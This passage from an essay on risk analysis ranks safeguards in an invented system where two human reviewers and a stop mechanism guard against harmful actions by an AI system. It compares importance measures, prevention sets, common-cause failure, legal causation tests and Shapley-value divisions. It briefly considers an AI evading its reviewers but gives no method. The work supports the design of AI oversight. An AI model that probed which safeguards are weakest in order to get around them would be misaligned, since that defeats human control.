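Another warning concerns recovery actions, in which staff notice a failure and correct it in time. If analysts assume that recovery nearly always succeeds, the components involved fall in the ranking. Suppose the company has only A and B, but its analysts assume that when both miss an action, a manager notices and halts it 99 times in 100. A's FV and RAW are then 0.091 and 1.82, the same as with four reviewers, even if no manager is actually watching. The NRC suggested checking how the categories would change if recovery actions were removed from the model.

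### Choosing safeguards that work together

Youngblood (1998), in *Applying Risk Models to Formulation of Safety Cases*, saw difficulties in using importance measures to classify components. According to Borgonovo and Cillo, one of his objections was that the components the measures identify as important may not include a complete path set, which is a combination of components that prevents the accident. An organisation could look after everything at the top of its list and still lack such a combination.

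This can happen even in the small invented system. Suppose the company can maintain only two of its three safeguards. FV and RRW rank A and B highest, but {A,B} is not a path set, because the reviewers need a working stop mechanism. RAW and Birnbaum importance would lead the company to keep C and one reviewer, which is a path set. But RAW does not prevent the problem when the company uses thresholds. In the system with four reviewers, only C is highly significant, but C alone is not a path set, because someone must trigger the stop mechanism.

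Youngblood describes an alternative called Top Event Prevention Analysis, a method for finding a collection of items that is both necessary and sufficient for the desired level of protection. Blanchard and Youngblood set out the steps in *Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization Case Study*. The analyst first finds the minimal cut sets, then chooses a level of prevention, which is the number of failures to guard against in each cut set. The analyst can exclude items that fail too often to rely on. Finally, the analyst writes down the ways of protecting against each cut set and combines them.

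The minimal cut sets in the invented system are {A,B} and {C}. At level 1, the company has to keep A or B working to guard against {A,B}, and it has to keep C working to guard against {C}. Combining these requirements gives:

(A or B) and C = (A and C) or (B and C)

The results, {A,C} and {B,C}, are called prevention sets. At level 1, they are the same as the minimal path sets. If the analyst excluded A because it was too overloaded to rely on, only {B,C} would remain.

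At level 2, the company must guard against at least two failures in every cut set. This is impossible for {C}, which has only one member, so the system has no prevention set at level 2. However well the company maintains its existing safeguards, the failure of C alone can still cause the harm. If the company added a second stop mechanism, D, that was sufficient on its own, the cut sets would be {A,B} and {C,D}, and the only prevention set at level 2 would contain all four safeguards.

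Blanchard and Youngblood give an example with three air compressors and a backup supply of nitrogen. Thresholds of 0.005 for FV and 2 for RAW select the nitrogen supply and the air filters, but none of the compressors. Prevention analysis at level 2 adds the air receivers and at least one compressor, so the selection includes a complete path for the air. Blanchard and Youngblood conclude that analysts cannot dismiss a component below the thresholds as unimportant without further analysis.

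Blanchard and Youngblood also tried both approaches on a model of a pressurised water reactor. About fifty groups of components inside the containment could fail in the harsh conditions after an accident. The plant's operator would want to know which groups it needed to qualify, meaning to show that they could withstand those conditions. An FV threshold selected 13 groups, and prevention analysis selected 17. They then assumed that the selected groups would survive and all the others would fail.

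| Groups that survive | Core damage frequency per year |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.000024 |
| 13 groups selected by FV | 0.00018 |
| 17 groups selected by prevention analysis | 0.000025 |

With the FV selection, core damage was more than seven times as frequent as in the original model. The comparison was not quite fair because prevention analysis protected four more groups, and Blanchard and Youngblood acknowledge that a lower FV threshold might have been necessary. Prevention analysis also gave them more than 180,000 prevention sets to choose from, and they picked the one that required the fewest groups to be qualified. Still, they could not tell from the FV ranking that the 13 groups were not enough. They found that out only when they calculated the risk with everything else failed.

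A prevention set does not guarantee a low risk either. If the company maintained A and C but let B's review lapse, it would still have a complete path set, but the risk would rise to 0.1009, about nine times its present level. The set prevents harm only when all its members work, and A misses one action in ten. The company would therefore need to calculate the risk for each prevention set it considered.

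The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the NRC in its 2000 letter that some plants were already using prevention analysis instead of importance measures. It agreed that the method might be good for defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019) later applied the same reasoning to spacecraft in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*. They consider risk models suitable for deciding how reliable each part must be, as long as analysts consider complete paths to success instead of individual components. For the company, a complete path consists of someone who notices the harmful action and a mechanism that can stop it.

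Researchers are also adapting the method to cyberattacks, where the threat is an intelligent opponent. *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (2024) reports more efficient computation but no workable measure yet of how difficult an attack would be. An AI system that tried to evade its reviewers would pose a similar problem, because a prevention set identifies which safeguards must work but not how hard they are to defeat.

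### When both reviewers miss for the same reason

The calculations so far assume that A and B miss actions independently. In a common-cause failure, several items fail from one shared cause, as when both reviewers rely on the same misleading log. Suppose that 20% of each reviewer's failure probability, or 0.02, comes from a shared cause. The other 0.08 comes from causes that affect only that reviewer. Both reviewers then miss an action if the shared cause occurs, or if it does not occur but each of them misses the action separately:

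P(both miss) = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.026

This compares with 0.01 when the misses are independent. The total risk rises from 0.01099 to 0.0272, although each reviewer is about as reliable as before.

If the company now drops A's review, B misses an action with a probability of 1 − 0.98 × 0.92 = 0.0984, and the risk becomes 0.0993. (The probability is slightly below 0.1 because both kinds of cause can occur at once.) RAW for A is therefore 0.0993 / 0.0272, or about 3.6, down from 9.18. The product rule for groups also fails badly here, because multiplying the two reviewers' RAW values gives about 13, while the group's RAW is 36.7.

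A now looks much less important by RAW, but the risk after its removal is almost the same as before, 0.0993 compared with 0.1009. RAW has fallen because the present risk is higher. A reviewer can have a low RAW either because the backup is very good, as with four independent reviewers, or because it is poor. If both reviewers always missed the same actions, dropping either one would not change the risk, so each would have a RAW of 1.

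Treating the shared cause as a basic event of its own makes its importance visible.

| Basic event | Birnbaum | RAW | FV | RRW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | 0.993 | 36.7 | 0.734 | 3.69 |
| A's separate causes | 0.078 | 3.6 | 0.235 | 1.30 |
| Failure of C | 0.974 | 36.7 | 0.037 | 1.04 |

The shared cause now ranks first on every measure, though it ties with C on RAW, because it is fairly common and has no backup. A's position depends on whether the analyst counts the shared cause among A's failures. A's FV is 0.235 without the shared cause and 0.964 with it. In Appendix A, the NRC warned that common-cause failures can enhance or obscure a component's importance, and it asked plant operators to check that their categories took account of this.

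The best way to improve the system also changes. When the reviewers were independent, perfecting A would have reduced the risk by a factor of 10.99. With a shared cause, training that eliminated all of A's separate misses would reduce it by a factor of only 1.30, because the shared cause would still mislead both reviewers. Eliminating the shared cause, perhaps by giving the reviewers separate sources of information, would reduce the risk by a factor of 3.69. Youngblood and Dezfuli likewise point out that reducing common-cause failures takes extra engineering to remove the influences that supposedly redundant parts share.

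## What the measures say about safeguards already removed

Now suppose the company removes all three safeguards over several years, and the reviewers' misses are independent again. Together, the removals raise the risk by 0.989, from 0.01099 to 1. The order of removal affects how much each step adds, but not the total.

### The same removals in a different order

| Order of removal | Added by the first | Added by the second | Added by the third |
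|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.0899 | 0.8991 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.0899 | 0.8991 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.9890 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, losing A leaves B, who still catches nine harmful actions in ten. Losing B as well leaves nobody to raise the alarm, so every harmful action goes ahead, and switching off C then makes no difference. In the second row, C is switched off while B is still reviewing. B can raise the alarm but nothing responds to it, so removing B's review afterwards makes no difference. In the third row, C is switched off first, and the whole system fails immediately.

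B's removal therefore adds 0.8991 in one order and nothing in the other two, although this reviewer's error rate is the same in all three. C's removal adds from 0 to 0.989. Averaging over all possible orders would eliminate this dependence, but the company removed its safeguards in only one order.

How bad each step looks also depends on whether one measures it by subtraction or by division. In the order A, B, C, dropping A's review multiplies the risk by 9.18 and dropping B's multiplies it by 9.91, so by division the two decisions are about equally bad. By subtraction, dropping B's review is ten times worse, since it lets through 899 more harmful actions in every thousand attempted, against 90 for A's. The multiples are similar only because dropping A's review had already raised the starting risk for the second multiple.

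The gap widens with the number of backups. Suppose the company starts with four equally good reviewers and drops them one at a time while C stays in place. The four removals add about 0.0009, 0.009, 0.09 and 0.9. The last removal adds a thousand times as much as the first, although the reviewers differ only in when they were dropped.

### Importance after each removal

The next table follows the order A, B, C and recalculates every measure after each step. The present risk is 0.1009 after the first removal and 1 after the other two.

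| Already removed | Safeguard | Birnbaum | RAW | RRW | FV | Fractional contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.0999 | 1 | 100.9 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| A | B | 0.999 | 9.91 | 100.9 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| A | C | 0.9 | 9.91 | 1.009 | 0.0099 | 0.0089 |
| A and B | A or B | 0.999 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.999 |
| A and B | C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| A, B and C | any of the three | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

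A removed safeguard always has a RAW of 1, because the present risk is already the risk without it. RAW is therefore useful for assessing a proposed removal but not for ranking removals that have already happened. To calculate A's earlier RAW, an investigator would have to rebuild the fault tree as it stood the day before A's review ended.

Birnbaum importance does not depend on the item's own failure probability, so A's value stays at 0.0999 when the company removes A. It rises to 0.999 when the company removes B too, because if A then came back and caught everything, only a failure of C could let an action through. RRW rises for the same reason. Both measures compare the present with a perfect reviewer, which the company never had. Bringing back the old A, who misses one action in ten, would reduce the risk from 1 to 0.1009. Bringing back the old B instead would reduce it by the same amount,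 even though removing B added ten times as much risk as removing A.

With both reviewers gone, nobody triggers C, so it has a Birnbaum importance of 0 and a RAW of 1 even though it still works 999 times in 1,000. A manager could fairly report that switching C off would not change the risk. It would change what the company has to do to recover, because bringing back one reviewer reduces the risk to 0.1009 if C is still there but would not reduce the risk if C were gone.

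The last row describes the system with no safeguards left, and none of the five measures distinguishes one removal from another. Perfecting any one safeguard would leave the risk at 1, so Birnbaum importance, RAW and RRW have the same values as for an item that makes no difference to the risk, and fractional contribution is 0. FV is 1 for all three safeguards because each belongs to a minimal cut set, {A,B} or {C}, that has certainly occurred.

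### Cheap first steps and useless single repairs

One of the two problems here comes from redundancy. When several safeguards back one another up, removing the first seems to matter little because the others cover for it, but removing the last seems decisive because none are left. This already happens when reviewers A and B are both removed and C is still in place. Restoring either reviewer would then help a great deal. The same thing happens when reactor staff take two backup pumps out of service at once.

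The other is overdetermination, in which an outcome has more than one sufficient set of causes, so undoing any single cause would not have prevented it. It begins only when the company has removed both reviewers and C. Either the absence of both reviewers or the absence of C is then enough for the harm. Restoring A, B or C alone, or both reviewers without C, leaves the risk at 1. The risk falls only if the company restores a complete path set. Restoring C with one reviewer does this and reduces the risk to 0.1009.

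When safeguards are redundant, their ranking depends on when each was removed, but an investigator who knows the dates can still calculate how much each removal added to the risk. Overdetermination is harder to deal with, because the usual test for a cause, whether the outcome would have happened without it, doesn't work.

### The but-for test and the NESS test

Lawyers usually apply the but-for test, under which conduct counts as a cause of harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. When a harmful action goes ahead after all three removals, no single removal counts as a cause by this test, even though the action would very probably have been stopped if the company had made none of them.

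Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, a law journal article on causation, discusses cases with the same structure, such as two fires that merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. By the but-for test, neither fire contributed, a result Wright calls absurd. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, conclude that the test is valid only when there is no overdetermination.

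One repair is to count a condition as a cause if it was either necessary for the harm or sufficient by itself. This would cover the fires and C, whose absence is sufficient by itself, but not the reviewers. With C gone, A's absence was not necessary, and it was not sufficient either, because B could have raised the alarm. Wright describes a New York case from 1904 with the same difficulty. Twenty-six mill owners each discharged too little sewage into a creek to do any harm alone, but the combined stench made a neighbour's property useless. The court held that all of them had caused the damage.

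The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test handles all these cases. A condition contributed to an outcome if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the test in 1959, and Wright developed it and removed several of their restrictions. A's removal passes because the absence of both reviewers was sufficient for the harm, while B's absence alone was not. B's removal passes for the same reason, and C's passes because it was sufficient by itself. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the test and that courts increasingly do so when they learn of it, though he is its main advocate.

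A minimal cut set is nearly the same as a NESS set, because both are sufficient and have no superfluous members. So in a system like this one, given that the harm occurred, FV is the probability that an item's failure was a NESS cause, and fractional contribution is the probability that it was a but-for cause. The two were almost equal for each safeguard at the start. After the last removal, FV is 1 and fractional contribution is 0 for each safeguard, which means that every removal certainly contributed to the harm but none was necessary for it.

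Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects that the NESS test does not define what makes a set of events sufficient. If someone dies after drinking poisoned tea, it is unclear whether the set must also include the fact that nobody gave an antidote, or that the victim was not immune. In a fault tree, the analyst stipulates which events count and which combinations are sufficient.

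An older worry is whether an absence can cause anything. Wright quotes John Stuart Mill on a sentry who was missing from his post when the enemy surprised an army. Mill thought the sentry's absence produced nothing and was only the lack of something that would have prevented the surprise. He still counted such conditions as part of the full cause. Wright and Puppe hold that omissions can produce effects as well as allow them. An investigator ranking lost safeguards doesn't have to settle this, because all three removals leave absences.

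### A safeguard that nobody would have used

The fault tree does not show whether one failure pre-empts another, and this matters to Wright. In one of his cases, a rental company failed to repair a car's brakes, and the driver hit a pedestrian without ever trying to brake. The court held that the bad brakes were not a cause. Wright explains that a brake begins to work only when someone presses the pedal, so the driver's failure to press it pre-empted the rental company's failure to repair the brakes.

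He contrasts this with an example from Hart and Honoré, in which two people must each turn off a switch to prevent a fire, and neither does. Neither switch depends on the other, so both omissions count as causes.

The company's stop mechanism, C, resembles the brakes. It halts an action only after a reviewer raises the alarm, and with both reviewers gone, no one raises it. On Wright's account, removing the reviewers caused the harm that followed, and removing C did not. This holds even if the company removed C first, because causation depends on the order in which the safeguards operate.

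Suppose instead that C were an automatic monitor that checked every action. Halting an action would then take two signals, one from C and one from either reviewer, and neither would wait for the other. The fault tree would be identical, but the three removals would be like the two switches, and all of them would count as causes.

An analyst cannot use the tree to distinguish the two designs. As Bäckström and colleagues note, the usual static calculation does not represent time or the order of events. An investigator who relies on FV will therefore count C's removal as a cause in both designs.

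The legal scholar David Fischer objected that a reader could swap the two omissions in Wright's first explanation of the brake case, in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), and reach the opposite conclusion. Wright concedes that the explanation was so brief that it allowed this. Fischer argued that courts can settle such cases only by policy.

### Actual causation and degree of responsibility

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) defines causes with structural equations, which state how each variable depends on the others. For the company, the equation is T = max(min(A, B), C), where A, B and C each equal 1 if that safeguard is gone and 0 if it is in place and working.

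Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, set out the definition in three conditions:

- The proposed cause and the outcome both really happened.
- In some contingency, with certain other variables held at chosen values, the outcome depends on the proposed cause. The outcome must also persist in that contingency if the cause is left as it was, even when any of the remaining variables return to their actual values.
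- The proposed cause has no superfluous parts.

The second condition is a but-for test that allows some of the background to change. With all three safeguards gone, the harm does not depend on C. But if A were restored, the harm would happen without C and not with it, so C's removal is a cause. A's removal is also a cause, because if C were restored while B was still gone, the harm would depend on A. The same holds for B.

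Chockler and Halpern then count how much of the background has to change. If the smallest number of changes is k, the degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). When a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. At 6 to 5, each winning vote is decisive already and the responsibility is 1. In the company's system, each removal needs one change:

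responsibility of A = responsibility of B = responsibility of C = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2

So the measure identifies all three removals as causes, which the but-for test could not do. It does not rank them, however. If the company had dropped four reviewers and C, restoring C would still make any one reviewer decisive, and every removal would still score 1/2. When the minimal cut sets share no members and all of them have occurred, each removal scores 1 divided by the number of cut sets, regardless of how many members each set has.

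The measure does rank the safeguards before anyone removes them. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure fault tolerance, where a component with responsibility 1 is a single point of failure. When all three safeguards work and the company stops a harmful action, C has responsibility 1 for stopping it. Each reviewer has responsibility 1/2, because the outcome would depend on that reviewer only if the other were removed.

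Halpern admits that counting changes is naive and discusses alternatives. One gives each variable a weight and replaces k with the total weight of the variables that must change. If the company gave C a weight of 3 and each reviewer a weight of 1, each reviewer's removal would score 1/4 and C's would stay at 1/2. This ranks the removals, but the ranking comes from the weights, which someone would have to justify.

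Another alternative counts how many changes would make the item decisive. For each safeguard, there are three ways to restore one or both of the others. C becomes decisive in all three, and A in only one, when C returns without B. This three-to-one ratio matches Birnbaum's structural importance. Halpern has not worked out the consequences of this version, though he cites experiments suggesting that people do consider the number of ways when they assign responsibility. The count depends on a safeguard's position in the system, and the dates of the removals don't affect it.

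The scores also depend on how much detail the model contains. In Chockler and Halpern's standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. In a model that includes only the throws, both throws are causes and each has responsibility 1/2. If the model also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's throw is no longer a cause. Suzy's responsibility is then 1, or 1/2 if the modeller excludes cases in which Billy throws and misses.

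The company's model can be refined in a similar way, to distinguish harm that follows because nobody raised an alarm from harm that follows because an alarm went unanswered. After all three removals, there are no alarms to go unanswered. C's removal could matter only through an unanswered alarm, so it is no longer a cause and its responsibility falls to 0. Each reviewer's removal scores 1, or 1/2 if the modeller rules out an alarm that is neither answered nor unanswered. This agrees with Wright on the brakes. Halpern and Pearl accept that two closely related models can produce opposite answers, and regard this as a feature of their definition. For the investigator, whether C's removal counts as a cause therefore depends on a modelling choice, while A's and B's removals score equally in either model.

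### Raising the risk and causing the harm

Removing a safeguard can cause a particular harm without adding risk, and it can add risk without causing a particular harm. Of every thousand harmful actions attempted after the company drops A's review, with B and C still in place, about 101 go ahead. About 11 of them would have gone ahead anyway, and A's review would have stopped the other 90. For any one of the 101, there is therefore an 89% chance that A's removal was a but-for cause.

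A removal can also cause harm without adding risk. If the company removes C, then A, then B, removing the two reviewers adds no risk because the risk is already 1. Both of their removals are still NESS causes of any harm that follows the last removal. On Wright's account of the brakes, they are the only causes of that harm, and C's removal, which added the entire 0.989, caused only the harm that occurred while at least one reviewer was still raising alarms. An investigator therefore has to determine which safeguards were missing at the time of each harmful action.

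Wright and Puppe credit Schopenhauer with the observation that we often call the final change that completes a sufficient set "the cause", when the cause is really the whole set. In the order A, B, C, we would therefore tend to blame whoever dropped B's review. The added risk would support blaming that person, but only because somebody else had already dropped A's review.

Chockler and Halpern use a measure called degree of blame to judge a decision by what the person knew when making it. They define it as the person's expected degree of responsibility over the situations they considered possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

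Suppose that each manager at the company knows the failure probabilities and the earlier removals but expects no further ones. Suppose also that a removal counts only when the lost safeguard would have done its own part. For one attempted harmful action, in the order A, B, C, the simple model gives these results:

| Removal | Added risk | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.090 | about 0.09 |
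| B | 0.899 | about 0.90 |
| C | 0 | about 0.50 |

For A and B, blame nearly equals added risk, because in almost every case where the removal leads to harm, it is a but-for cause with responsibility 1. Removing C adds no risk but still gets about half the maximum blame, because the harm it contributes to is overdetermined. In the more detailed model with unanswered alarms, C's blame would be 0.

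The degree of blame also depends on what the manager should have known. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Given what the doctor believed, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer might argue that the doctor should have read the literature, and the degree of blame is high given what the doctor would then have known. If the manager who dropped A's review should have known that B and C would be removed as well, the degree of blame for that first decision rises from about 0.09 to about 0.45.

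## Dividing a joint rise in risk among several removals

Removing all three safeguards raises the risk by 0.989. The increments calculated in the order the company removed the safeguards add up to that figure, but they depend on that order. The degree of responsibility does not depend on the order and is the same for all three removals. Several other methods consider the removals together and differ mainly in how they handle the part of the rise that comes from combinations, such as losing both reviewers.

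### Adding up small changes

Borgonovo and Apostolakis introduced the differential importance measure (DIM) in 2001. It gives the share of a small change in risk that comes from one item. As Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, explains, DIM overcomes the difficulty that older measures have with groups of basic events. If dq is a small change in an item's failure probability, then:

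DIM(A) = Birnbaum(A) × dq(A) / sum of Birnbaum × dq over all items

The numerator of A's DIM is the slope of the risk with respect to A's failure probability, multiplied by the change in that probability. The denominator is the sum of that product over all items. Since all items share this denominator, their values add up to 1, and the DIM of a group is the sum of its members' values. Birnbaum importance does not add up this way. The risk with both reviewers failed minus the risk with both working is 0.999, but the reviewers' separate Birnbaum values add up to only 0.1998.

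The analyst has to decide how much each failure probability changes relative to the others. DIM ranks the items as Birnbaum importance does if the probabilities all rise by the same small amount, and by fractional contribution if they all rise by the same small percentage.

| Small change in every failure probability | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.832 |
| Same percentage | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.047 |

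The two reviewers together therefore account for 17% of the rise in the first case and 95% in the second.

Using percentage changes, the analyst can also compare a safeguard with the number of harmful actions the AI system attempts each year. This comparison isn't possible with Birnbaum importance, because a yearly rate and a probability have different units. If the number of attempts and all three failure probabilities each rose by 1%, the attempts would account for 34% of the increase in harmful actions that go ahead, each reviewer for 31%, and the stop mechanism for 3%.

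All of this holds only for small changes. If each failure probability rises by 0.001, the slopes predict that the risk will rise by 0.00119, which is correct to three significant figures. A removal is much larger. It raises a reviewer's failure probability by 0.9 and C's by 0.999, and the same calculation then gives:

0.0999 × 0.9 + 0.0999 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.999 = 1.17

The actual rise is 0.989, and a rise of 1.17 would take the risk above 1. The slopes give the wrong total because each one is correct only while the other items stay as they are. A's slope is 0.0999 at the start, 0.999 once B is removed and 0 once C is removed. Dividing each term by 1.17 would give shares that add up to 1, but they would be shares of an impossible rise. DIM is also undefined after the last removal, because every slope is then 0 and the formula divides 0 by 0.

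### Individual effects and interactions

Borgonovo and Smith (2011), in *A Study of Interactions in the Risk Assessment of Complex Engineering Systems*, divide a change in risk of any size into terms that add up exactly to the whole change. Each item's individual effect is the rise in risk if only that item changes. For each pair, they take the rise when both items change and subtract the two individual effects, which leaves the pair's interaction. They continue in the same way with groups of three and more.

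| Term | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|
| A alone | +0.0899 |
| B alone | +0.0899 |
| C alone | +0.9890 |
| Interaction of A and B | +0.8092 |
| Interaction of A and C | −0.0899 |
| Interaction of B and C | −0.0899 |
| Interaction of A, B and C | −0.8092 |
| Total | +0.9890 |

The interaction of reviewers A and B is positive because they back each other up, so losing both raises risk by much more than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction of A and C is negative and exactly cancels A's individual effect, because removing A adds no risk once C has gone. The last term cancels the interaction of A and B for the same reason.

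An item's total effect is the sum of all the terms that include it. Borgonovo and Smith point out that this equals the part of the change that would disappear if that item alone had stayed as it was. For A, the total effect is 0.0899 + 0.8092 − 0.0899 − 0.8092 = 0, and it is also 0 for B and C. The total effect is a numerical version of the but-for test, and it fails in the same way when the outcome is overdetermined.

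Without overdetermination, the total effects can add up to more than the actual rise. If the company dropped both reviews and kept C, each reviewer's total effect would be 0.899, because keeping either one would prevent most of the rise. The two effects add up to 1.80, almost twice the actual rise, because each includes their whole interaction. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) notes the same multiple counting in the total indices that statisticians use to explain variance.

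Borgonovo and Smith tested the decomposition on a NASA model of a lunar mission with about 800 basic events, of which 393 remained after the software discarded the least probable cut sets. They raised the failure probabilities together, within their uncertainty ranges. One event had a total effect of about 35% of the rise in risk but an individual effect of only 0.3%. The event with the third-largest total effect accounted for about 17%, nearly all of it individually. An analyst who changed one item at a time would have chosen to control that third event, and could then have prevented only about half as much of the rise as by controlling the event with the 35% effect.

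They also suggest a way to test whether interactions matter for a particular change. The analyst increases the change step by step until interactions make up more than a chosen share of some item's total effect. With the 10% limit they used for the lunar mission, the company could ignore the interaction between its reviewers only if each one's failure probability rose from 0.1 to no more than about 0.111. Tripling both workloads takes the interaction far past that limit, to two thirds of each reviewer's total effect.

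### The Shapley value

The decomposition does not determine how much of an interaction to attribute to each item. Analysts can divide it using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing what people gain by working together. To calculate this value for the company, the analyst considers every possible order of removing the safeguards, records how much each removal adds to the risk, and averages these amounts for each safeguard.

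| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.0899 | 0.8991 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.0899 | 0 | 0.8991 |
| B, A, C | 0.8991 | 0.0899 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.0899 | 0.8991 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 0.9890 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 0.9890 |
| Average | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.629 |

Every row adds up to 0.989, so the averages do too. C accounts for 64% of the rise and each reviewer for 18%.

The same values follow from splitting each interaction equally among its members. A gets its individual effect, half of each interaction with one other safeguard and a third of the interaction of all three:

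0.0899 + 0.8092/2 − 0.0899/2 − 0.8092/3 = 0.180

The values are also the same if the analyst starts with no safeguards and restores them one at a time, because each order of restoration is an order of removal in reverse. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020) describes this equivalence in terms of joining one group or leaving the opposite one. The Shapley value also includes repairs made after other safeguards have returned, so it can rank removals that measures based on single repairs could not.

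The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule meets four requirements, which *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) lists:

- The shares add up to the whole.
- Two members that add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- A member that never adds anything gets nothing.
- If the total is the sum of two quantities, each member's share is the sum of its shares of the two.

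The last requirement is natural for risk. If the AI system attempts two kinds of harmful action, a safeguard's share of the expected harm from both should equal the sum of its shares for each. The requirement is harder to justify when the outcome is whether one particular action went ahead, because two yes-or-no outcomes do not add up to a third. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which measures how responsible each fact in a database is for a query's answer, concludes that when answers are not numbers, the requirements do not show that the Shapley value is the best measure or the only reasonable one. The case for the Shapley value is therefore stronger when an investigator is dividing added risk than when a court is dividing responsibility for a single incident.

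The equal treatment of A and B is also open to dispute. In the company's actual order, dropping B's review added ten times as much risk as dropping A's, and whoever dropped B's review could have known that A's was already gone. The Shapley value does not reflect either fact, so it suits an investigator who wants to know how much the loss of each safeguard mattered regardless of timing, but not one who is judging the managers.

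Unlike the degree of responsibility, it does separate C from the reviewers. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) traces Shapley-based measures of responsibility to the argument that a cause has more influence if many sets of changes would make it decisive. C has more such sets than either reviewer, but the degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest one.

### The removal that disables the system

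Reliability engineers arrived at nearly the same calculation by starting from a different question. In 1975, Barlow and Proschan proposed measuring an item's importance by the probability that, as items fail one after another, its failure is the one that brings the system down. *On the extensions of Barlow-Proschan importance index and system signature* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2011) shows that if all orders of failure are equally likely, this probability is a Shapley value and depends only on the system's structure.

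The company's system fails when C is removed or when both reviewers, A and B, are removed. The three can be removed in six orders. A's removal is decisive only in the order B, A, C, and B's only in the order A, B, C. C's removal is decisive in the other four. The Barlow-Proschan importance is therefore 1/6 for each reviewer and 2/3 for C.

These values differ slightly from the Shapley shares of 18%, 18% and 64% because Barlow and Proschan's measure treats the system as either up or down. Dropping the first review lets through 90 more of every thousand attempted harmful actions, but the system still counts as up, so the measure assigns that removal no share. If every safeguard worked perfectly until its removal, the two calculations would give the same values.

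C is four times as important as a reviewer by Barlow and Proschan's measure and three times as important by Birnbaum's structural importance. Both measures count the combinations of the other items' states in which an item is decisive. Birnbaum's measure weights these combinations equally, while Barlow and Proschan's weights each one by how often it arises when items fail in random order.

Each reviewer's importance falls quickly as more reviewers are added. With four reviewers, C is decisive unless all four are removed before it, so its importance is 4/5. The remaining 1/5 is divided equally among the reviewers, so each has an importance of 1/20.

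### Attributable fractions in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when several causes contribute to one disease. The population attributable fraction of a risk factor is the share of cases that would not have occurred if the factor had always been absent. The formula is the same as for fractional contribution, and the fractions fail to add up for the same reason. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) describes a study of a childhood brain tumour that considered birthweight and how much processed meat the mother ate. The two factors had an attributable fraction of 79% together, but 56% and 52% separately, even after adjustment for each other.

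In 1995, Eide and Gefeller proposed removing the risk factors one after another and recording how much each step adds. In one of their examples, smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and occupational dust together accounted for 51.2%. If smoking is removed first, the sequential attributable fraction of dust is therefore 10.0%. A different order would give different figures, so they also defined the average attributable fraction, a Shapley value equal to the mean over all orders.

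Applied to the invented system as it stood at the start, the average attributable fraction ranks the safeguards the other way round. The analyst now asks how much of the initial risk of 0.01099 would disappear if the safeguards never failed, again averaging over all orders:

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional contribution | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.090 | 1.908 |
| Average attributable fraction | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.091 | 1 |

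The reviewers rank highest because this calculation divides the risk before any removal, most of which came from both reviewers missing the same action. The Shapley values of 0.180, 0.180 and 0.629 divide the rise in risk after the removals. Both calculations average in the same way, so the rankings are opposite only because the calculations divide different quantities.

Epidemiologists also deal with causes that affect one another. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) gives the example of a change in diet, which may prevent some strokes directly and others by lowering blood pressure. Removing poor diet therefore changes how much there is to gain from treating blood pressure afterwards. Most earlier calculations ignored such indirect effects. Ferguson and colleagues include them by simulating each intervention on a causal graph of the risk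 factors, under the strong assumption that the graph leaves out no common causes.

Safeguards can also affect one another. Suppose that when one reviewer is removed, the other takes over the paperwork and misses two harmful actions in ten instead of one. Dropping the first review now adds 0.190 to the risk instead of 0.090. The Shapley values change much less, to 0.196 for each reviewer and 0.596 for C. Ferguson and colleagues likewise found in their stroke data that ignoring causal links could badly distort the sequential fractions but affected the averages less, because errors in different orders partly cancel.

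### Choosing a division

| Method | What it measures | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM, equal small changes | Share of a slight rise in risk when every safeguard gets slightly worse | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.832 | 1 |
| Individual effect | Rise in risk if this were the only removal | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.989 | 1.169 |
| Total effect | Part of the joint rise that keeping this one safeguard would have prevented | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
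| Shapley value | Average rise in risk from this removal over all orders | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.629 | 0.989 |
| Barlow-Proschan importance | Chance that this removal is the one that disables the system | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 1 |
| Average attributable fraction | Share of the original risk that came from this safeguard's failures | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.091 | 1 |

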